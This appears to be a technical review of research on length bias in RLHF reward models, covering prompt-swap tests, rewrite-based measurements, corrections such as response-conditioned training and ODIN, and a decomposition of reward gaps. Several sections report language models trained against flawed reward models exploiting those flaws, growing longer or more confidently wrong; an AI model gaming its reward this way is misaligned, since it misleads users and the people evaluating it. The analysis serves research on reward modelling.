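Each model picked the shorter response in some pairs, so length alone did not determine their choices. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct did so in 60 pairs, and annotators agreed in 35 of them (58%). Annotators preferred the shorter response in only 39% of all pairs, so this model had learned something useful besides length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the shorter response in 93 pairs, and annotators agreed in 40 of them (43%), which is hardly better than the 39% expected from picking shorter responses at random.

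Part of the difference between a model that picks the longer response 84% of the time and data that favours it 60% of the time comes from counting choices. If length were the only clue a model had, it would get the most pairs right by picking the longer response every time. Minimising the training loss would give the longer response a reward advantage of about 0.4, since $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.6, and even that small advantage would make the model pick it every time. The share of longer responses picked therefore measures how consistently a model favours length rather than how many points it awards for it.

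### Connecting length to the choices that survived

The preprint gives accuracies by length difference only for the original prompts, not for the empty or swapped ones. Cai and colleagues also do not report whether the models favoured the longer response in the choices that stayed the same when the prompt changed. The two findings could therefore concern different pairs. A model might pick longer responses mainly when the prompt asks for detail, and those choices might be the ones that change when the prompt is removed.

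The published figures limit how far this could be true. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct picked the longer response in about 308 pairs. When the prompt was emptied, it changed its choice in 29 pairs and kept it in 339. If all 29 changed choices had first gone to the longer response, 279 of the 339 surviving choices would favour it, or 82%. If none had, the share would be 308 of 339, or 91%. The same calculation gives 80% to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 71% to 84% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These ranges are approximate because the total correct choices across the reconstructed groups differ by one to five pairs from the totals implied by the models' published overall accuracies.

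So when these three models made the same choice with an empty prompt, they usually chose the longer response. Neither table shows that length was the reason. Consider a third invented reward model, which counts the separate pieces of information in a response without checking whether they are true. An answer that is 100 words longer usually contains more of them, so this model would nearly always pick it. It would also do badly when annotators had preferred a much shorter answer, perhaps because the long one was wrong or wandered off the question. Its accuracy by length difference could look much like that of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

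Some evidence that the preference may be for information rather than length comes from language models used as judges. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, which does. In controlled experiments, they found that length affected the judges' preferences through information mass. This result may not carry over to reward models trained on a few thousand human choices. But a reward model that favours information could be hard to distinguish from one that favours length unless a test varies the two separately.

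### Rewriting the pairs so that length points both ways

Always picking the longer response scores almost 60% on the original evaluation set, so Cai and colleagues built a second set on which this rule should score 50%. They had GPT-4o turn each original pair into two new pairs with the same prompt, one in which the rejected response is longer than the chosen one and one in which it is shorter. The rule therefore gets one of the two pairs right.

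GPT-4o wrote two new versions of the chosen response, each with a similar meaning but a different length. It then expanded the rejected response until it was longer than one of these versions, and shortened it until it was shorter than the other. A program checked the lengths, and GPT-4o had to judge each rewrite equal in quality to its original.

Cai and colleagues asked volunteers to check these pairs, telling them to consider only the meaning and to disregard length and format. The volunteers agreed with 90.5% of the labels. This supports the labels as judgements of content, but does not show which responses people would prefer without that instruction.

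The six ordinary reward models score between 54% and 61% on the rewritten pairs. Their average falls only from 60.1% on the original set to 58.0%, though Cai and colleagues call the drop notable, and Llama-3.1-8B-Base improves from 56.25% to 59.04%. Models that judged only by length would have scored 50%. All six scored higher, so most of them had probably learned something about content as well.

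The overall score cannot show how much a model favours length. A model that got 60% right whether the chosen response was longer or shorter would be inaccurate but have no length bias. Another could also score 60% overall by getting 95% right when the chosen response was longer and 25% right when it was shorter. Telling them apart requires a separate score for each half of the pairs, and Cai and colleagues publish only the combined figure.

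*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports accuracy separately for pairs whose chosen response is longer and for the other pairs. It uses unaltered pairs from Anthropic's data, where the chosen response is longer in 58% of cases. After the paper's correction for length, accuracy falls on the first group and rises on the second. Overall accuracy drops slightly, as one would expect when a model relies less on length and the longer response is the chosen one in most of the test pairs.

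The rewriting may also have left many rejected responses unusually long or unusually short, because GPT-4o padded or condensed them but rephrased the chosen ones. A reward model that preferred medium-length answers could then score above 50% on length alone. These changes might also have made the rejected responses visibly worse, which would help explain why the volunteers agreed so well with the labels even though each pair had originally been the two best replies to a message.

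The rewrites also do not separate length from information. GPT-4o was instructed to "add relevant details or elaborations" when expanding a response, so a scorer that counted facts would often favour the expanded version too.

In a more direct experiment, Cai and colleagues had each chosen response rewritten at three lengths with the same meaning and scored all three. With ordinary reward models built from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores rose with length. Because the prompt and the underlying answer stay the same, the increase can't be due to more careful volunteers writing longer responses. This is the paper's best evidence that adding text to a response raises its score, although the added text may include extra detail.

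### Following an instruction about length

If reward models detect length so readily, one might expect them to use it when a prompt asks for a particular length. Cai and colleagues tested this by taking two rewritten versions of the same chosen response and adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less." They set the limit between the two lengths, so only one version met it, and that version was the correct choice.

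The ordinary reward models scored between 49% and 53%. Cai and colleagues conclude that the models detect length but cannot apply that information to an instruction.

The implications of a score near 50% for length bias depend on the mix of instructions. The construction Cai and colleagues describe uses an upper limit, for which the shorter version is always correct. If every instruction were of that kind, a model that always picked the longer version would score 0%, and a score near 50% would be evidence against a strong preference for length. Their general definition also allows instructions that ask for a given number of words "or more". With equal numbers of each kind, a model that always picked the longer version would score 50%. Judging from the published scores, each original pair seems to have supplied two test cases, which would fit one instruction of each kind, but they do not give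 the proportions.

With either mix, the prompt determines which version is better, so this test has a correct ranking, which the empty-prompt and swapped-prompt tests lack. The ordinary models did little better than guessing, so they made almost no use of the length instruction. They may still use other parts of the prompt, because checking a limit of 150 words requires some ability to count, and the training data may have contained few such requests.

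The models could quickly learn to follow length instructions. Cai and colleagues added ordinary preference pairs with length instructions to the training data, following an earlier method called LIFT. Reward models trained this way scored 84% to 95% on length instructions. In one variant, they replaced the question in the added examples with the words "empty prompt" and kept only the length instruction. Those models still scored 86% to 91%, so they hardly needed the question to learn to follow length instructions. On the rewritten pairs, where the correct choice depends on content, their accuracy was only 50% to 61%. During training with one of the other variants, accuracy on length instructions rose quickly, while accuracy on content rose slowly and then fell slightly after accuracy on length instructions had peaked.

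### Comparing one response under two prompts

Ordinary training has the model compare two responses to one prompt. As a fix, Cai and colleagues propose response-conditioned training, which also has the model compare two prompts for one response.

Suppose the prompt asks how vaccines work, and the chosen response has 120 words while the rejected one has 60. Cai and colleagues make one example from the chosen response by adding an instruction that it breaks, such as a limit of 80 words. The model must score the response lower with the instruction than without it. They make another example from the rejected response by adding an instruction that it meets, and the model must score that response higher with the instruction than without it. They note on their slides that this requires no outside language model, because a program can count the words and write the instruction.

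Write $x^-$ for the prompt with an instruction that the chosen response breaks. Using the earlier split of the score into $a(x)$, $b(y)$ and $c(x,y)$, the reward gap for the chosen response is

$$r(x,y_c)-r(x^-,y_c)=\big[a(x)-a(x^-)\big]+\big[c(x,y_c)-c(x^-,y_c)\big].$$

Here $b(y_c)$ cancels because the response is the same on both sides, so a model that does not use the prompt always gets a gap of zero and learns nothing from the comparison. In ordinary training $a(x)$ cancels instead, and a model can reduce the loss without using the prompt.

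There is still a shortcut through $a$. A model trained only on the examples from chosen responses could lower the score whenever the prompt contained a length instruction, whatever the response. Cai and colleagues saw scores fall in this way even when the response met the instruction. The examples from rejected responses push $a$ in the opposite direction. With both kinds, a blanket penalty or bonus no longer helps, so the model has to use $c$, the fit between the instruction and the response. In the four models they retrained with only one kind, accuracy on the rewritten pairs was between 50% and 59%, no better than with ordinary training.

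The repaired models also train on the original preference pairs, which still shape $b$. The new comparisons do not directly penalise $b$ for favouring length. Cai and colleagues expect a model that has learned to treat length as an explicit requirement to stop treating it as a sign of quality. This may happen, since one network computes all three parts of the score, but the loss does not guarantee it.

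The repaired models do much better than the ordinary ones on the rewritten pairs. The comparison also includes ODIN, an earlier method that trains a reward model to separate length from quality.

| Accuracy on rewritten pairs | Response-conditioned training | Ordinary training | Gain over ordinary training (points) | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.44% | 55.59% | 16.85 | 60.90% |
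| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 70.74% | 54.26% | 16.48 | 60.90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.07% | 59.31% | 13.76 | 67.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 70.51% | 59.04% | 11.47 | 60.37% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 71.47% | 60.75% | 10.72 | 63.56% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 69.55% | 59.14% | 10.41 | 56.12% |

According to the Papernotes summary of the conference version, Cai and colleagues find similar gains for two larger models. Gemma-2-9B rises from 53.45% to 63.56%, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 65.57% to 81.70%.

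The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the ordinary and repaired models may have been scored on different versions of the test set. Four of the six scores for ordinary training correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 376 but not out of 312, while five of the six scores for the repaired models fit 312 but not 376. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because nearly all the pairs missing from the smaller version would have to be ones that the ordinary models got wrong.

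The gains are also smaller with other training data. When Cai and colleagues trained the three Instruct models on Anthropic's dialogue data and tested them on the rewritten OpenAssistant pairs, response-conditioned training improved accuracy by 2.6 to 6.1 points. It beat ODIN by only 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Cai and colleagues also tested the effect of length more directly by scoring the same response at three lengths. The repaired models' scores varied much less than the ordinary models' did. They then used PPO to train a small language model against each kind of reward model. Its responses averaged 671 in length, probably in words, with an ordinary reward model built from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and 308 with the repaired version. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 38% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 44% with the repaired one. Training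 against the ordinary reward model therefore produced much longer responses that GPT-4o did not rate as better.

The repaired models do respond to at least one part of the prompt, scoring 85% to 93% on the length instructions. In a finer test, Cai and colleagues took pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one and raised the word limit in eight steps, from below both responses to above both. For the two repaired models they plotted, the reward gap widened when only the chosen response met the limit, then returned to its original size when both did.

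They did not repeat the empty-prompt or swapped-prompt test on the repaired models, so it is unknown whether those models make more use of the question itself or have only learned to read length instructions. If a repaired model scored 73% on the rewritten pairs with the original prompts and 60% without them, its agreement rate could be no higher than 87%, and the question would account for much of the improvement. If it scored 73% both with and without them, the improvement would probably lie in $b$, meaning that the model had become better at judging responses but no better at judging whether they answer the question.

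## Changing the length and keeping the prompt

Replacing the prompt doesn't change the two responses, so any difference between them could explain the reward model's choice. The complementary experiment keeps the prompt and changes the length of one response. If the response is otherwise the same and its score changes, the difference in length caused it.

Write $y_L$ and $y_S$ for a long and a short version of one response. The reward gap between them is

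$$r(x,y_L)-r(x,y_S)=\big[b(y_L)-b(y_S)\big]+\big[c(x,y_L)-c(x,y_S)\big].$$

Both versions have the same content, so a difference in accuracy or relevance can't produce the gap. But the gap doesn't show how much of it comes from $b$, which doesn't depend on the prompt, and how much from $c$, which does. A reward model that favours longer answers only when the prompt asks for detail would also have a positive gap on those prompts. We therefore need both kinds of experiment to show that a preference is for length and that it doesn't depend on the prompt.

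A rewrite rarely changes only the length of a response. The extra words add facts, repeat earlier points or pad the sentences. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling or tidy its layout, and a reward model may respond to those changes rather than to the length.

### Rewriting the rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose correcting for these side effects by comparing two rewrites. Suppose a short answer full of typos scores 2.0. GPT-4o lengthens it and also fixes the typos, and the new version scores 3.0. The rise of 1.0 combines the effects of length and spelling. GPT-4o then shortens its own long version, and the result scores 2.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the difference of 0.4 between them is a better estimate of the effect of length.

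For a response that starts out short, the estimate is

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{long})\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,\text{long}),\text{short})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is the rewrite of $y$ to length $w$. For a response that starts out long, GPT-4o shortens it first and then lengthens it. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the true effect under two assumptions. The side effects must follow the same distribution whichever way GPT-4o changes the length, and they must add to the score separately, without interacting with length.

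They tested the method by estimating how a film review's score changes when the review starts with a vowel, which should hardly matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. Comparing the original reviews made an opening vowel seem to lower the score, and so did comparing each original with one rewrite. This apparent effect grew as they added more typos. When they used two rewrites, the estimate stayed near zero.

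When they applied the method to released reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the difference in average score between naturally long and naturally short responses. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such naive comparisons.

Eight randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix show how much the second rewrite can matter. The reward model ArmoRM scored responses from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum. The longer version scored higher in all eight comparisons between the original and the first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. It scored higher in five of the eight comparisons between the two rewrites, by an average of only 0.002. One original, a forum post about shooting games written without capital letters, scored 0.117. Its lengthened version scored 0.155 and the shortened rewrite 0.147, so about four fifths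 of the increase remained after the shortening.

Eight examples are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the first assumption is doubtful for length. Lengthening tends to add detail and shortening tends to remove it, and a side effect that reverses with the direction of the rewrite doesn't cancel. The method therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of information. The method could also underestimate the effect of lengthening. In another of the eight examples, GPT-4o expanded a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, then kept some of the added explanation when it shortened the list again. If the second rewrite is still longer than the original, the difference in length between the two rewrites is smaller than the difference between the original and the first rewrite, so the difference in scores should be smaller too.

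These results are good evidence that correlations and single rewrites can exaggerate length bias, but not that the bias is mostly an illusion. Cai and colleagues compared one response at three lengths, which avoids part of the problem because all three versions were rewrites.

### Length bias in released reward models

*One Bias After Another* uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure the effect of length on five released reward models. Four of the five were near the top of the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

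The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They asked the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times longer while keeping the answer, which raised its average to 477 words. Each reward model then chose between the incorrect solution and one of the two correct versions. The last column of the table shows accuracy after a correction described below.

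| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Change (points) | Long solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 69.8% |

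The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution when that solution was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the incorrect solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% when it was long. The researchers attribute this bias to overcorrection, since the models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses.

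A reward model may reasonably give a lower score to a correct 477-word solution to a school problem, but it shouldn't rank that solution below a wrong answer. The researchers lengthened only the correct solution and left the incorrect one as Llama first wrote it, so this is the kind of single-rewrite comparison Reber and colleagues warn about. A small language model told to more than double the length of a solution may introduce mistakes or tiresome repetition, and the newer reward models may be penalising those. Shortening the long solutions again and rescoring them would show how much of the drop is due to length.

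For the correction in the last column, the researchers averaged the reward model's final-layer activations for long correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. For the four newer models, this raised accuracy on long solutions by 2 to 19 points and changed accuracy on concise ones by less than one point. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on long solutions fell to 46.6%, so its earlier success had depended on the solutions' length or on something that came with it, such as the added explanation.

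The newer models' scores still rise with length on ordinary data. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score is between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they partly reflect that some questions need longer answers. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. A reward model can therefore have a clearly positive correlation in pooled data and still penalise a deliberately lengthened solution.

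Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a similarly mild preference in *PiKa*. To build a training dataset, they had GPT-4o write several responses to each of thousands of difficult prompts and used a reward model to select among them. Their default reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above. In a sample of 5,000 prompts with five responses each, the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The selected response was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

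With 5,000 prompts, a difference of 10.8 points is far too large to be due to chance, but it is small in practical terms. The chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. These figures fit Yin and colleagues' conclusion that length is not the main influence on the reward model's decisions. Yin and colleagues did not alter any response, so even the mild preference might be for completeness rather than length, since completeness matters on expert-level questions.

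Hu and colleagues report a less reassuring result in an appendix, where they compare ten reward models' scores for concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. One of the ten was FsfairX, for which Reber and colleagues also estimated the effect of length. GPT-4 wrote the three kinds of answer separately, so they differ in content as well as length. The result confirms that many reward models favour fuller answers but can't show that they favour length itself.

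### Changing length and content separately

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses two kinds of altered response. Content-fixed versions change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler and repeated sentences. Length-fixed versions change the content but keep the length roughly the same, for example by removing details or substituting other information. GPT-4o-mini wrote both kinds, and a separate classifier checked whether the meaning had changed or stayed the same as intended. Filler and repetition add words without facts, so the content-fixed versions separate length from information better than rewrites that add detail.

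Researchers can diagnose length bias by looking for preference flips. Suppose a reward model prefers a 300-word response A to a 150-word response B to the same prompt. Researchers shorten A to about the length of B, or lengthen B to about the length of A, and score the pair again. If the model now prefers B, the preference has flipped. They repeat this with several versions and call the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip.

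By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were length-biased. Kim and colleagues had kept only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so this figure does not estimate the rate in preference data generally. They also describe the scorer as a reference reward model but identify it only as OpenLLaMA-3B, a small base language model, so its original choices may have been weak. The rule also counts flips that any rewording would cause. If A led B by a tiny margin, a rewrite that kept both meaning and length might also reverse the order. The rate of flips under such neutral rewrites would be a baseline.

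They then retrained reward models on the altered pairs. If shortening A made the model prefer B, the new training pair labelled B as better than the shortened A. That label came from the reward model's preference at equal length, not from a human comparison. They also trained the models to prefer an original response to a version of similar length with worse content.

The retrained models lost much of their preference for length but did not become good at judging content. On human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response, the original reward model chose the preferred response 24.9% of the time and the fully retrained version 49.3%. Guessing would give 50%, both here and on the first version of RewardBench, where average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 71.8% to 49.1% for ordinary chat and rose from 33.4%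 to 52.9% for safety. The retrained model was close to chance in every RewardBench category.

Training a language model against it still worked better than training against the original. Average response length on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, fell from 2,048 to 1,118. The win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, or from 19.0% to 37.2% after a statistical adjustment for length. Given the RewardBench scores, better judgement of content is unlikely to explain these gains. Removing the incentive to write long responses may have been enough to produce them.

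### When a longer answer is better

Hu and colleagues argue that people often have good reason to care about length, because longer answers usually carry more information. If so, an experiment should not treat every effect of length as an error. In their human evaluation, GPT-4's concise answers beat its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, while its detailed answers did so 61.6% of the time. When they compared each answer with a reference of similar length, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. The gap between concise and detailed answers shrank by only about half, so people were probably not responding to length alone.

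Their experiments with GPT-4 as judge also compared answers with versions that contained the same text three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. A judge that simply rewarded length would have preferred them. The same check would be easy to run on reward models and would need no rewriting by a language model.

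The right length also depends on the request. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast open-ended requests for an explanation, where people tend to want detail, with narrow questions, where they want a direct answer. Their reward model has three parts and computes

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+p(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

The quality score $q$ should be uncorrelated with length, the length score $\ell$ should follow length closely, and $p$ sets how much length should count, based on the prompt. If $p$ is large for a request to explain photosynthesis and near zero for a question about the boiling point of water, an extra 100 words will help only the first answer. This preference belongs to $c$. Under a random prompt, it would depend on how much length the new question needs, rather than the old one.

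They compared this adaptive model with an ordinary reward model and two earlier corrections. One balances the training data by length, and the other is ODIN, which Cai and colleagues also used for comparison. All four models were trained on WebGPT data.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Error rate, length-sensitive pairs | Error rate, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
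| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive model | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two uniform corrections made fewer errors on length-neutral pairs but many more on length-sensitive ones, and their overall accuracy fell. The adaptive model lost less accuracy on length-sensitive pairs, and its overall accuracy was one point higher than with ordinary training.

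Despite the names of the two groups, Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by reading the prompts. The table therefore shows that the adaptive model balanced its errors better, but it doesn't show that the model identified which prompts call for a long answer.

A second experiment tests this more directly with data from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The researchers lengthened the response people had preferred and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The ordinary reward model's accuracy changed greatly in every forum. The change in the adaptive model's accuracy varied more closely with the correlation between length and human ratings in each forum. Four forums are a small sample, but the result suggests that a reward model can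 learn to reward length where readers value it.

A reward model that scores the longer version of a response higher may be right to do so if this happens mainly when the prompt calls for detail. If it happens equally for every prompt, the model is probably using length as a general sign of quality. That can be reasonable when little is known about the request, but not when the prompt is available.

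### Replacing one bias with another

Even a successful correction for length can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how reducing a reward model's reliance on one flaw can lead the language model to exploit a different one. The paper shares some authors with *One Bias After Another* and uses the highest-ranked reward model from that paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

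They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. The reward was the reward model's score minus a length penalty:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}.$$

They used penalties of $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At $\lambda=8$, the penalty subtracted 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change.

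Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and that reward models already favour confident answers. The tests in *One Bias After Another* support the second point, since the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty.

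This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. A model under pressure to be brief may also leave out intermediate reasoning or recalled facts that would have helped it answer correctly. In that case, brevity itself would have lowered accuracy, and the model need not have shifted to exploiting another flaw. Comparing responses of equal length with and without expressions of doubt could help distinguish the two explanations.

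Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't reliably detect the problem. After training, the language model may write responses unlike those in the test set, and which of the reward model's flaws it exploits depends partly on how it wrote before training. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set but different starting language models. Any score computed on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each response. But training leads to a clean improvement in one case, an improvement with side effects in another, a new bias in a third and overcorrection in the fourth.

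One published correction estimates the overall trend of score with length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this cut the average pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. A language model trained against such a reward model chooses among responses to one prompt, so the low pooled correlation would be misleading.

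The remedy is to train a language model against the corrected reward model, or use that reward model to pick the best of many responses, and then measure more than the length of the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Cai and colleagues' PPO runs, for example, don't show whether the shorter responses were also more confident or less accurate.

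## Measuring the reward gap under many prompts

An agreement rate shows whether a reward model's choice changed when the prompt did, but not how close the choice came to changing. Mao and colleagues measured the reward gap, scoring each response pair under many prompts instead of one replacement prompt. They first did this for QRM-Llama3-8B, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, then used the same kind of measurement to choose training pairs for a new reward model.

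One experiment tested QRM on response pairs from two of its training datasets. Each pair's reward gap was calculated under its original prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The random-prompt gaps centred near the original values. A graph shows their mean and standard deviation, but the datasets are not named and no summary figures are given.

If the original prompt contributed much to a gap, replacing it with unrelated prompts should shrink the gap on average, even if the choice stays the same. An average gap near the original value doesn't guarantee a high agreement rate, however, because the gaps may vary widely between prompts. Suppose a pair has an original gap of 1.0, and its gaps under random prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0. About 2% of random prompts would reverse the choice if the standard deviation were 0.5, and about 31% would if it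 were 2.

QRM is a much stronger model than the six that Cai and colleagues trained. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, reports that it scores 91.2 on the RewardBench benchmark, and the datasets used in its final training stage contain roughly a million pairs. Too little training might explain the six small models' high agreement, but not QRM's stable gaps.

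QRM's design makes its gaps harder to interpret, however. Dorka started from an existing reward model, froze it, and trained simple predictors on top of it for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and code readability. Another small network reads only the prompt and decides how much each attribute counts. The score is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m(x)\,q_m(x,y),$$

where $q_m$ is the predicted rating for attribute $m$ and the weights $g_m(x)$ are positive and add up to 1. If the ratings did not respond to the prompt, a new prompt could change only the weights, and a response that led on all 19 attributes would stay ahead under any prompt. Several of the attributes overlap, including four separate ratings of overall quality or helpfulness, so such leads may be common.

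The pairs also came from training data, whereas Cai and colleagues used held-out pairs. A model that has memorized which response did well in training could keep scoring it higher under any prompt, so the gaps might be less stable on new pairs. The result also provides little evidence about length, because Dorka had already adjusted the ratings to reduce their correlation with verbosity, and Mao and colleagues did not check whether the stable gaps favoured longer responses.

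### Splitting the gap

The scores alone do not determine a unique split into $a(x)$, $b(y)$ and $c(x,y)$. Adding one point to $b$ for a response and subtracting one point from $c$ for that response under every prompt changes no score. Determining how much of a gap belongs to the responses alone therefore requires another rule.

Mao and colleagues write the gap between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ as

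$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)=\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)+\Delta r_{\text{rel}}(x,y_1,y_2).$$

The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ must be the same for every prompt. The prompt-related gap $\Delta r_{\text{rel}}$ is whatever remains, and averaged over prompts it must give each response an even chance of winning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

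On their slides, Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap as showing which response the model would prefer if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related gap is the extra preference that comes from knowing the prompt.

Suppose a reward model scores a long explanation of the tides, $y_1$, and a short one, $y_2$, under three equally weighted prompts. The prompt-free gap that satisfies the equation is about 0.85.

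| Prompt | Reward gap | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap | Chance that $y_1$ wins on the prompt-related gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the tides in detail | 2.0 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 76% |
| What causes the tides? | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Explain the tides in one sentence | −0.5 | 0.85 | −1.35 | 21% |

The three chances average about 50%, as the rule requires. This reward model has a general preference for the long explanation, and the request for detail adds 1.15 to that preference. The request for one sentence subtracts 1.35, which is enough to make the shorter explanation score higher.

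Binary search can find the 0.85 because the average chance always falls as the trial value for the prompt-free gap rises. Trial values of 0 and 2 give average chances of 66% and 28%, so the answer lies between them. Trying 1 gives 47% and 0.5 gives 57%, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 1, and each further trial halves the interval. The search needs only scores from the existing reward model.

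The rule above averages chances of winning, so a few enormous gaps can't outweigh all the others, as they can in a plain average of the gaps (0.83 for the three here). An appendix by Mao and colleagues illustrates this with an extreme case. One response scores a million under 0.1% of prompts and zero under the rest, while the other scores zero under those few prompts and one under the rest. The first response has an average score of 1,000 and the second just under 1, yet the second wins under 99.9% of prompts. The rule gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 in favour of the second response.

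Mao and colleagues derive the rule from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They treat each gap as a random choice between the two responses, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Choices based on the prompt-related gap must carry no information about the choices the full model makes on average over prompts. Choices based on the prompt-free gap must carry no more information about the full model's choice under a particular prompt than about its average choice.

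These conditions have a useless solution, in which the prompt-related gap is infinitely positive and the prompt-free gap infinitely negative for every pair. Both sets of choices would then be constant and carry no information. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues also require the prompt-related choices to be as unpredictable as possible over the whole dataset. They prove that giving both responses in every pair an even chance meets all these requirements.

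The proof does not show that this is the only split that meets the information conditions. The prompt-related gap could favour the first response in some pairs and the second in others, as long as these leanings cancelled out over the dataset and were uncorrelated with the model's average choices. Balancing each pair separately is a sensible convention, but the conditions don't require it.

### Which prompts to average over

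The three prompts about tides had equal weight. In general, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by $P(x\mid y_1,y_2)$, the probability that it produced this pair of responses. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the prompt's frequency times the probability that it would produce both responses. A request for a soup recipe would almost never produce two explanations of the tides, so it gets almost no weight.

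This avoids a weakness of the swapped-prompt test, where both responses are usually off topic. It also fits the idea of an unknown prompt, because someone shown two explanations of the tides could roughly guess the question.

But the weighting can defeat the purpose of the split when only the original prompt could plausibly have produced the responses. The original then receives nearly all the weight, so the prompt-related gap must be close to zero to give each response an even chance of being preferred under that prompt. The method would count nearly the whole gap as prompt-free, even if the reward model's preference depended entirely on the prompt.

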